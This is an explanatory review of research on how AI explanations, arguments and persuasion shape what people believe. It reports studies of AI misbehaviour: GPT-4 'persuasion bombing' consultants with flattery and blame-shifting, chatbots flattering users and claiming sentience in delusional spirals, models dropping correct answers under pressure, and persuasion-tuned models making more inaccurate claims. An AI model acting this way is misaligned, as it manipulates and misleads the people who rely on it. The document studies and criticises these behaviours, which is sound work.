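- **Book reviews.** Bansal and colleagues also asked people whether book reviews were positive or negative. Here, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, although they reduced it in the other two tasks. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people could judge easily without help.
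- **Fact-checking.** Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment had the evidence one click away. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase overreliance there, and people often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.
- **Exam problems.** Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates very hard science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of them wrong. People who thought they might solve a problem with more time judged 47.4% of answers correctly without an explanation and 61.0% with one that argued for the answer. For people who could not solve the problem, the figures were 46.7% and 51.2%.

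The exam results are especially relevant because the explanations were the same and only the readers' knowledge varied. Someone with partial knowledge can notice a bad step in an argument, while someone with none has to take it on trust. People who could not solve the problem accepted more wrong answers than right ones, with or without an explanation. People who already knew the solution did not need an explanation and were slightly less accurate with one (76.9% compared with 80.0%). But each group had only 25 people, so dividing their answers three ways by self-rated familiarity leaves small numbers.

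Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations of this type are "persuasive but not informative", though their overall figures are slightly more favorable. The explanations raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. With about 100 answers of each kind per group, the difference between those two increases could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the explanations improved people's judgment. It does show that people are poor judges of what they can learn from an explanation. Participants found 83.0% of these explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards.

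Other results show that being able to check an AI's explanation does not ensure that people answer more accurately. Cohen and colleagues also used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. As with the LSAT questions, all the information was on the screen. In one version, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation in words or a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose after the explanation even though their accuracy did not. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning a verbal explanation back into shapes takes effort, which may have left people less able to test it.

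Kim and colleagues expected that most people could notice the contradictions in Theta's explanations, yet people accepted most of the wrong answers that contained them. Motivation may be part of the reason, since Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount, while Cohen and colleagues paid for each correct answer. Such differences between studies make it hard to tell how much ease of checking matters. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly by varying how hard the explanations were to check within the same maze task. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance, as Zhu, Truong and colleagues note in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026).

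Some reasons are easy to confirm but prove little, both for the homeowner with the broken boiler and for the people who judged students' profiles. The homeowner can confirm that the boiler broke down twice this winter, but that doesn't show whether it needs replacing.

### A measure of whether reasons expose errors

Most of these experiments ask whether an explanation makes people accept more answers. Zhu and colleagues propose a score for the explanations themselves. They call the quality they want to measure "error verifiability", meaning how well a justification lets a reader tell whether the answer is right. The score, v_bal, is calculated in four steps:

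1. A rater sees a question and an answer without a justification, and judges whether the answer is right.
2. A rater sees the same question and answer with the justification, and judges again.
3. The responses are sorted into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the judgment in step 1 was correct.
4. The score is the average, across the four groups, of the share of correct judgments in step 2.

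The shares in this example are invented:

| Answer | Judgment without the justification | What the justification needs to do | Correct judgments with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | Keep the rater's confidence | 0.95 |
| Right | Rejected | Win the rater over | 0.80 |
| Wrong | Rejected | Avoid misleading the rater | 0.70 |
| Wrong | Accepted | Reveal the mistake | 0.40 |

v_bal = ¼ (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 0.71

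The score weights all four groups equally, however many responses each contains. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a rater accepts every answer. The rater is also correct 90% of the time, but scores 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones. These average to 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Like d′, the score therefore doesn't rise just because a rater tends to accept answers. It also partly accounts for how hard each answer was to judge in the first place.

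Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as raters because the full set of tests would have needed a great many people. They compared the models with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition-style mathematics problems. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5 in the settings they adopted. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when shown no justification and 80.9% when shown one, a difference that could well be due to chance. The results below therefore describe how AI raters judge answers, and people may judge them differently.

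Training that made a model more accurate did not make its justifications more useful. Zhu and colleagues followed Tulu 3.1, a small open model, through its training. Its accuracy on school arithmetic rose by as much as 56 percentage points, but v_bal changed little. That score was highest after the model had learned from example answers, and fell after training on preferences between answers. Of the wrong answers that raters had accepted without a justification, the share they caught after seeing one fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training made the reasons for wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues to the mistakes. If so, this is another way that training on what people like produces persuasive answers.

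Across seven models, the more accurate ones also tended to have lower scores, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models become more persuasive as they become more capable. Another possible explanation is that a strong model gets only the harder questions wrong, and those mistakes are difficult to spot however the reasons are worded. Sorting answers by the first judgment corrects for this only roughly. All seven models are also well behind the best current ones.

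Changing the style of the justifications rarely helped. On school arithmetic, rewriting them as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language lowered the score for all three models tested, and the effects were mixed elsewhere. Hedging the answers a model was least sure of worked no better than hedging every answer and usually raised the score by less than 0.02.

Two methods that added information did better. For mathematics, a model compared its answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out any disagreement, which raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. This didn't work reliably for factual questions. For those, a stronger model had to check each claim and mark the doubtful ones, which raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09. These gains are modest, and a developer with a reliable checker could also use it to correct the answer before the user sees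 it.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Moral advice rarely has a right answer to check it against, so the question is whether people weigh the reasons at all. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

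In the main experiment, 663 people rated what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. They then put questions of their own to a chatbot and received useful replies. Finally, they saw advice to take the selfish option, apparently from the same chatbot, and rated the dilemma again. The advice came in three versions of similar length:

- **Good reasons.** The extra $100 could pay for education or new equipment, and the uncle will probably understand.
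- **No reasons.** The recommendation was followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma.
- **Absurd reasons.** Laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated, and "mythical fortune-telling squirrels" favour the higher price.

The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. The reported averages imply that good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people were deferring to the recommendation, not responding to the arguments. That is somewhat too strong, because the experiment was too small to reliably detect a 3-point difference. The experiment does rule out a large benefit from good reasons. *Justification optional* (Krügel and colleagues, 2026) supports their conclusion with a larger sample of 1,269 participants, who accepted moral advice with reasons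 no more readily than advice without them. The same was true when participants believed the advice came from a human.

People who read the absurd reasons moved about 7 points towards the generous option, away from the advice. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and treat it with caution, but the difference between absurd reasons and no reasons was large. The quality of the reasons therefore does affect how users respond.

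People seem to judge each piece of advice separately. In an earlier experiment with 490 people, Landes and colleagues had the chatbot first give half the participants useless replies, such as recommending interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. These participants rated the chatbot as much less trustworthy, but its sensible-sounding advice about the dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

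Landes and colleagues think that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it. Such a check would catch an absurd reason like the one about squirrels, but probably not a false promise of lower gas bills, which sounds sensible.

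## What happens when a chatbot dismisses alternatives or defends its answer?

Research on persuasion between people suggests that arguing against an alternative wins over slightly more readers than leaving it out, while mentioning it without rebutting it wins over slightly fewer. Users can also raise alternatives themselves. When they challenge a chatbot, some models defend wrong answers and others give up correct ones, and small changes in the wording of the challenge can strongly affect the response.

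### Leaving out, mentioning and refuting

Researchers divide persuasive messages into three types according to how they treat the other side. Advice to replace the boiler could take any of these forms:

- **One-sided:** "Replace it. A new one will break down less often and come with a guarantee."
- **Two-sided, without refutation:** the same advice, plus "A repair would be cheaper if the fault is in a small part."
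- **Two-sided, with refutation:** both of the above, plus "But a boiler that has failed twice this winter will probably fail again, and two more call-outs would use up the saving."

Meta-analyses by Mike Allen (1991) and Daniel O'Keefe (1999), which pooled the results of many experiments, both found that messages that refuted the other side persuaded most, one-sided messages came next, and messages that mentioned the other side without refuting it persuaded least. The average differences were small. O'Keefe also found that people considered speakers more credible when they refuted the other side than when they presented only their own. Outside advertising, mentioning the other side without refuting it did not make speakers seem more credible. In advertisements it did, without making the message less persuasive, perhaps because people expect advertisers to hide drawbacks.

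The plain boiler answer leaves open the possibility of a cheap repair, so on this evidence it would persuade the fewest homeowners. The persuasive answer never mentions the cheap repair, and would probably persuade more people if it did and then argued against it.

Refutation usually serves the user better than omission. The homeowner learns that a cheap repair is possible and gets a claim about future breakdowns that an engineer can check. But a chatbot can refute a weak objection and omit a strong one, and a reader who has seen one objection answered may assume the others can be answered too. Refutation can also have a lasting effect. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire found that people who had read a counterargument along with its refutation resisted later attacks on their belief, an effect he called inoculation. A homeowner whose chatbot has already explained why repairs don't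 last may pay less attention to an engineer who recommends one.

### Chatbots that oppose, agree or give both sides

Most of that research used speeches, essays and advertisements, which readers couldn't answer. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead had 83 students each talk with one of three chatbots for about five minutes about whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. All three were built on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The opposing chatbot disagreed with every argument the student made, the reinforcing one agreed with every argument, and the balanced one offered an argument on each side.

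| Chatbot | Students who changed their stance | Trust in the chatbot (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 59% (16 of 27) | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 33% (9 of 27) | 5.17 |
| Balanced | 31% (9 of 29) | 5.49 |

The opposing chatbot changed significantly more minds than the balanced one. Song and colleagues report in their detailed results that it did not change significantly more minds than the reinforcing one, but in their summary they report that it did. The counts narrowly support the detailed results, with a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

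A third of the students changed their stance after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they said. A move from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, and some students may have changed their stance because they thought the question over. Only the extra change among students whose chatbot opposed them, between 25% and 30% of the students, is plausibly due to the chatbot's opposition.

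The experiment doesn't show whether dismissing the other side persuades better than acknowledging it. Only the opposing chatbot argued for a conclusion the student didn't already hold, so only that chatbot could change the student's mind. A direct test would need three chatbots that recommend the same thing and differ only in how they treat the alternative.

The students trusted the opposing chatbot least, even though it influenced them most. Eight of those who found it useful credited its logic and reasoning, while three called it pushy or rigid. Two complained that it changed its opinions, but it was designed to switch sides if a student came round to its view. Few people have strong feelings about the topic, so users might respond very differently to a chatbot that opposed their religion or politics.

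People seem to trust a chatbot more when it presents opposing views, including people who distrust the press. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints* (Dolan, 2026) reports two studies by Shreya Dubey and colleagues, who built a chatbot called Infobot. It offered eight headlines about climate change, four from the scientific mainstream and four arguing against climate action or calling climate change a hoax. Users picked headlines and read short summaries. The first study compared 84 people with strong conspiracy beliefs in general with 93 who had weak ones. The second compared 23 people who believed in climate conspiracies with 35 who didn't. In both studies, the believers trusted the chatbot more than the comparison group did and were keener to use one again.

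Both groups in the first study opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles, but the believers spent significantly less time reading the mainstream ones. Offering both sides still got them to open articles they might otherwise have avoided. Everyone used the same balanced chatbot, so these studies can't show how much of the trust came from the balance.

Dubey herself doubts that balance is always desirable, because placing a hoax theory beside the scientific consensus suggests that the two deserve equal weight. Similarly, in the boiler example, if the engineer has already found a cracked heat exchanger, an answer that gives repair and replacement equal space misleads the homeowner. A good answer has to dismiss bad alternatives, but a user who sees only the text can't easily tell whether a dismissal is justified.

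### When the alternative is the truth

Dismissing alternatives is especially dangerous when a user already believes something false, because one of the alternatives is then true. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that doesn't change in light of conflicting evidence, so a chatbot that explains such evidence away makes recovery harder.

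In one log, a user asked a chatbot to write a ritual-like message that would maintain the chatbot's personality, then pasted the result into conversation after conversation. The chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". This flattering account in effect replaced a much simpler explanation, that a language model will usually play a character when a user pastes in a description of one.

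Moore, Anthis and colleagues had a language model label messages between 19 people and chatbots, using 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviour. Markers of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. The sycophancy figure covers much more than dismissing evidence, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots explained away facts that conflicted with a delusion. The model's labels agreed only moderately with the researchers' own (a kappa of 0.566), though the researchers agreed with one another only slightly better. These rates can't be applied to ordinary conversations because the 19 people came forward after being harmed.

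These chatbots dismissed alternatives on the user's behalf, whereas the opposing chatbot in Song and colleagues' experiment argued against the user. Users are more likely to notice when a chatbot contradicts them than when it helps protect a belief from doubt.

### Asking a chatbot to defend its answer

A user who doubts an answer may ask the chatbot to justify it. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied this in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, which Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes. They followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies to consultants who questioned its analysis. They found that the replies escalated in three steps, which they call "persuasion bombing":

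1. When a consultant first asked for clarification or justification, GPT-4 produced more statistics and information in support of its original conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of data and analysis that the user had not requested.
2. When the consultant pushed further, GPT-4 added apologies, flattery and assurances of its effort and transparency, but kept the conclusion.
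3. When the consultant still wasn't satisfied, GPT-4 used a wider range of tactics, combining claims to credibility with restated arguments and attempts to build rapport.

Randazzo and colleagues sorted the tactics into the three appeals of Aristotle's rhetoric:

| Appeal | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Apologised for errors but called them minor, displayed its calculations, or blamed missing information on the user |
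| Logic (logos) | Cited precise-looking figures and reframed the analysis to support its earlier reasoning |
| Emotion (pathos) | Echoed the consultant's language, agreed with their comments, and wrote "we" as if the two were partners |

Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers, concludes that checking an answer within the conversation can lead to more persuasion. This would undermine a common safeguard, in which companies rely on employees to review a chatbot's recommendations. The team's recommendations include checking facts outside the conversation and using separate AI systems as judges.

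Other accounts of the study give a different number of participants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes 244 consultants. Losey (2024), in *Report on the First Scientific Experiment*, gives the same number for a larger experiment on GPT-4 at BCG, published in 2023. Most likely, 244 consultants took part in the larger experiment and 72 of them tried to validate GPT-4's answers.

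### Is defending an answer a fault?

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on educational technology, objects that the study used a model from 2023, and he isn't sure that the business case has a correct answer. He also considers GPT-4's behaviour normal, arguing that a business student might well defend an analysis against a professor and that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer.

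His doubt about the correct answer is the weakest of these objections, since the larger experiment scored recommendations on its business case as right or wrong. The age of the model matters more, because developers have changed their training several times since 2023, and later models differ greatly from one another in how they respond to a challenge. The use of a single case is also a limitation, because a recommendation based on many figures gives a chatbot much more material for a defence than a question about a capital city does.

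Downes's point about normal behaviour is partly right. "Validate this" can mean "show me why this is right", and a chatbot that responds with calculations has done what the user asked. The three appeals are also so broad that a chatbot giving a polite and correct defence would use all of them by showing its working, citing figures and acknowledging the user's concern. Poungpeth and colleagues' audit of everyday conversations had a similar problem, because almost any explanation counted as persuasion.

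But unlike a chatbot, a student who defends an analysis risks a bad mark, and will usually give up a point they can't justify when the professor questions it. Randazzo and colleagues describe GPT-4 as apologising for errors while keeping the conclusion that rested on them. If it defended bad recommendations this way as readily as good ones, its defence didn't help consultants tell them apart. Testing this would require comparing its defences of right and wrong recommendations, which a count of rhetorical tactics doesn't do.

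The logs are also better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of how it affected the consultants. Randazzo suggests that people end up persuaded or "just simply beaten down". To measure this effect, researchers would need a second group whose chatbot answered the same challenges with short, neutral replies.

### Giving way to a user who is wrong

Many later tests have found the opposite problem, that models abandon right answers because a user objects. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 difficult reasoning and mathematics questions. After each answer, they replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", with no further information. The table shows how many right answers each model dropped and how many wrong ones it corrected.

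| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": dropped / corrected | "You are wrong!": dropped / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed its answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" but dropped 71% of its right answers when told "You are wrong!". GPT-5.2 dropped 54% of its right answers after the question and 23% after the contradiction. Gemini 3 Pro was much steadier, and its answers improved slightly when it was asked if it was sure.

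When told "You are wrong!", the four models overall dropped 30% of their right answers and corrected only 17% of their wrong ones. They may have replaced one wrong answer with another or been unable to solve the problem, so the low correction rate doesn't necessarily mean that they stubbornly kept their mistakes.

Asking "Are you sure?" was a useful check on one of the stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro, but a harmful one on another, GPT-5.2. The question led Gemini 3 Pro to correct seven wrong answers and abandon two right ones, while GPT-5.2 corrected six and abandoned 72. A user who didn't know the right answer couldn't tell from the change alone whether the new answer was better.

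### Apologies that change nothing

In a broader test, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, 2026) found that models usually keep their answers when challenged. They wrote 210 questions asking for facts, explanations or advice on subjects such as health, law, finance and religion. Fourteen models answered them and then faced challenges such as "That's baseless" or "You're not qualified to advise on this". A language model labelled the 32,340 resulting replies for what happened to the original claim and how the reply treated the user.

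The models kept their claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, abandoned it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. Yet 85.1% of replies validated the user through apology, praise or agreement, and only 2.3% openly pushed back. An apology from a chatbot is poor evidence that it has reconsidered its claim, since 58.7% of replies with an explicit apology kept the claim, compared with 68.1% of replies without one.

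This matches the second step that Randazzo and colleagues describe, in which GPT-4 apologised and kept its conclusion. It also supports Downes, because 14 other models did much the same on ordinary questions, often rightly. Two other language models judged about 96% of the initial answers to factual questions correct, so keeping those answers was almost always right and the apology was only a courtesy.

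The type of challenge also mattered. Models were 9.4 percentage points more likely than usual to keep their advice when a user questioned the evidence for it, and 6.7 points less likely when a user questioned the model's right to give advice. The consultants mostly asked for clarification and justification, and that kind of challenge seems to make a model more likely to defend its answer.

In 28.3% of replies about advice, the models referred the user to someone else, such as a doctor or lawyer. The share was 57.3% for health and 49.4% for law, but 14.3% for politics, where there is no obvious professional to recommend. A referral can be the best response to a doubtful user, but it can also let a chatbot avoid saying whether its original advice was wrong.

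These percentages depend on labels that people found hard to apply. Two experts agreed only moderately on what the model had done with a claim (a kappa of 0.54), mainly because they disagreed about when the model had softened one. Agreement rose to 0.67 when the only question was whether the model had kept or dropped the claim. The challenges also came from templates, so a model could be told "That's completely false" about an obviously correct fact, which few real users would write.

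### Which failure is commoner in newer models?

Chatbots show no steady trend towards either stubbornness or giving way. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reported a worrying move towards sycophancy in the newer models it tested. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) found some improvement. It gave models a made-up earlier answer to a multiple-choice question, followed by a user's objection, and scored them on both sycophancy and stubbornness. GPT-4 and two smaller versions of GPT-5 often gave way to users who were wrong and were seldom stubborn. The full GPT-5 scored low on both measures, with one exception.

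GPT-4 therefore appears to resist challenges in the consultant study and yield to them in this one. The difference probably comes from the task. The consultants questioned a long analysis that GPT-4 had just written, which gave it more material for a defence. In the multiple-choice test, the user rejected a short answer that the test had supplied and GPT-4 had never chosen.

GPT-5.2's results differ even more between studies. It abandoned 0.8% of its claims in Alnasser and colleagues' test, the lowest rate of the 14 models, but dropped more than half of its right answers when Saadat and Nemzer asked if it was sure. Saadat and Nemzer used hard problems, and GPT-5.2 got only two-thirds of them right, while Alnasser and colleagues' factual questions were easy for nearly every model. A model may keep its answers about well-known facts but give up its answer to a difficult calculation. The smallest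 DeepSeek-branded model in Alnasser and colleagues' test abandoned 40% of its claims, but capability didn't explain the overall pattern, since the strongest models also differed widely.

Two studies from late 2026 help explain why an objection sometimes produces a correction and sometimes a new mistake. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no content led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. On short factual questions, nearly all of a user's influence came from naming a different answer, and very little from saying the model was wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the result depends on how much the model may write before it answers again. Even a challenge with no content can prompt the model to find its own error if it has room to reason, but otherwise it has little to go on except the user's apparent disapproval.

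Chatbots, like people, can be swayed by confident wording even when it is wrong. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a casual but confident rebuttal changed models' answers 84.5% of the time, yet produced one of the smallest net gains in accuracy, 17.1 percentage points. Asking a model to judge between the competing answers produced the largest gain, 24.6 points, and the paper recommends doing this in a new conversation.

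Under repeated pressure, models can fail in a third way, by switching back and forth between answers. *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona, 2026) reports that some of seven older models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within one conversation. The advice a user took away would then depend on when they stopped asking. Four of the seven always corrected their errors when given a second chance, which again suggests that models can often recognise a right answer they have failed to give or defend.

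In the evidence from 2026, models challenged once keep their answer more often than they drop it. Keeping it is usually correct on easy questions. On hard questions, where users most need a reliable second look, the best-documented failure is giving in to the challenge. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and versions differ enough that results for one may not hold for the next.

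### Do people argue back?

All of this matters only if users object, and they seem to object less to an AI than to a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to another participant, but the same kind of language model wrote all the replies, which argued against each participant's view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their opinions more.

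According to Tomaino, people who believed they were talking to an AI openly disagreed less often, used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. He attributes this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. Changing someone's mind is satisfying, so people make less effort when they think it can't be done. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many described its opinions as fixed or hard-coded.

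People who argue back also strengthen their original opinion with each new reason they think of. Someone who answers "but it's easier to get motivated in the morning", for example, has come up with another reason for morning exercise. People who only listen don't build up this resistance to changing their minds.

Tomaino and Jung tested the explanation by changing the conditions. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. When participants received a single message that they couldn't answer, the AI had no advantage over a supposed human. This last result counts against the idea that people simply find an AI's arguments more objective or better informed, because the AI label should then have made a single message more persuasive too.

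The explanation fits all three results, but participants whose task is to persuade someone may also feel more committed to their opinion, which could make them harder to persuade even without any arguing. The participants also already held a view when the experiments began. A homeowner asking what to do about a boiler may have no position to defend, so the difference between an AI and a human adviser could be smaller.

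People can also argue with a chatbot without scrutinizing its answer. The questions in these experiments had no right answer, so keeping the original opinion was neither better nor worse than changing it. A homeowner who wants to keep the old boiler and argues for repair will keep finding reasons to repair it, even if the heat exchanger has cracked. People who believe an AI's position is fixed are also often mistaken, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to "You are wrong!" shows. A chatbot may concede as soon as the homeowner argues, and the homeowner may still not know what is wrong with the boiler.

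## How far do chatbots change what people believe and do?

One conversation with a chatbot told to persuade typically moves people's opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and most of that shift fades within months. The effects of ordinary advice are harder to measure because nobody decides beforehand what the chatbot should argue for. Most people say they follow such advice, but there is little sign that it does them lasting good.

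### A neutral chatbot and two that took sides

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans how much their government should spend on defence. Participants answered on an eight-point scale, exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot, then answered again. The "Decrease" chatbot talked about waste and what the money could do for schools and healthcare. The "Increase" chatbot presented a strong military as good for the economy. A neutral chatbot gave balanced information and asked open questions.

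| Chatbot | Average change in preferred spending | Difference from the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | −0.44 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Neutral | −0.25 | – |
| Increase | +0.18 | +0.43 (significant) |

The Increase chatbot's effect of 0.43 points is about 6% of the scale's range. People who talked to the Decrease chatbot lowered their preferred spending, but people who talked to the neutral one did too, perhaps because any discussion of the budget reminded them of other uses for the money. Without the neutral group for comparison, the Decrease chatbot would have seemed more than twice as persuasive as it was.

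The effect was also confined to the subject of the conversation. Participants rated five other areas of spending, including national security and public schools, and none of these ratings differed significantly between the groups.

Wise and colleagues conclude that framing an issue around people's values is enough to influence them, even when the facts are accurate. But their experiment didn't isolate framing. They told both partisan chatbots to steer the user subtly and "persuasively convince" them, and told the neutral one to avoid persuading. The partisan chatbots also made different arguments. The experiment therefore shows how a chatbot with a hidden aim to persuade can influence people, and a value-laden answer from a chatbot without that aim might influence them less. Also, 178 of the 514 people recruited dropped out or didn't complete the task, which could distort the results if people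 were more likely to leave when a chatbot disagreed with them.

Wise and colleagues also report a "backfire effect", in which an opposing chatbot hardened people's views, but their counts give reason to doubt this. They count 12 of 35 conservatives as backfiring against the Decrease chatbot, but 9 of 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot also favoured higher spending. Among liberals, they count 32 of 62 as backfiring against the Increase chatbot, but these people had kept their original preference rather than moving further from the chatbot's position. Of the other 30 liberals, 23 raised their preferred spending and seven lowered it.

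### Do people follow personal advice?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied advice that people could act on. In the study, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

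The control group's chatbot discussed hobbies and had no instruction to give advice, but it gave some anyway, and 59.5% of its users said they had followed it. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect easy suggestions, things people already meant to do, or a wish to please the researchers. Nobody checked what participants had done. The 16-point difference between the groups is better evidence than the 75.6% that people act on advice about problems that matter to them.

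People didn't seem much more selective when more was at stake. They reported following advice more than 60% of the time even when a language model had rated it as consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity.

A high rate of following advice doesn't necessarily mean that people relied on it too much, because the advice may have been good. Automated checks followed by a manual review found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages, and a filter removed those messages before participants saw them. The advice was therefore mostly safe, but this doesn't show that it was right for the person who received it.

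The advice had no detectable lasting effect on well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up the two groups were about equal. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Motivated people may be both more likely to follow suggestions and more likely to feel better. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

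Regular use may have effects that one conversation doesn't. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice on five consecutive days, and found that repeated use had a larger effect than personalisation on how competent and useful the AI seemed.

### Chatbots told to persuade

Experiments with chatbots told to persuade show how large the effects of deliberate persuasion can be. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

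The persuasive setups moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

- **Post-training**, meaning the later stages of training, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The most successful method used a reward model that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict changes in opinion. It chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies each time. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.
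- **Prompting** raised it by up to 27%. Of eight strategies, the best was to give plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals tailored to the listener's values did worse than the simple instruction.
- **Scale** added about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model.
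- **Personalisation**, which gave the model information about the user's opinions or background, added only 0.4 points on average.

Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. A developer can therefore change how persuasive a chatbot is by updating its post-training, and users would have no obvious way to notice.

More persuasive setups were often less accurate. Language models checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, and a sample of these ratings was compared with the judgments of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive features they had tested, they estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims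 were inaccurate.

False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one large model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the setups, the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. A model that produces many claims quickly may simply make more mistakes.

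### AI against expert human persuaders

A 10-point shift is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. Some of the same researchers compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

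| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

No human persuader clearly did better than the AI. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

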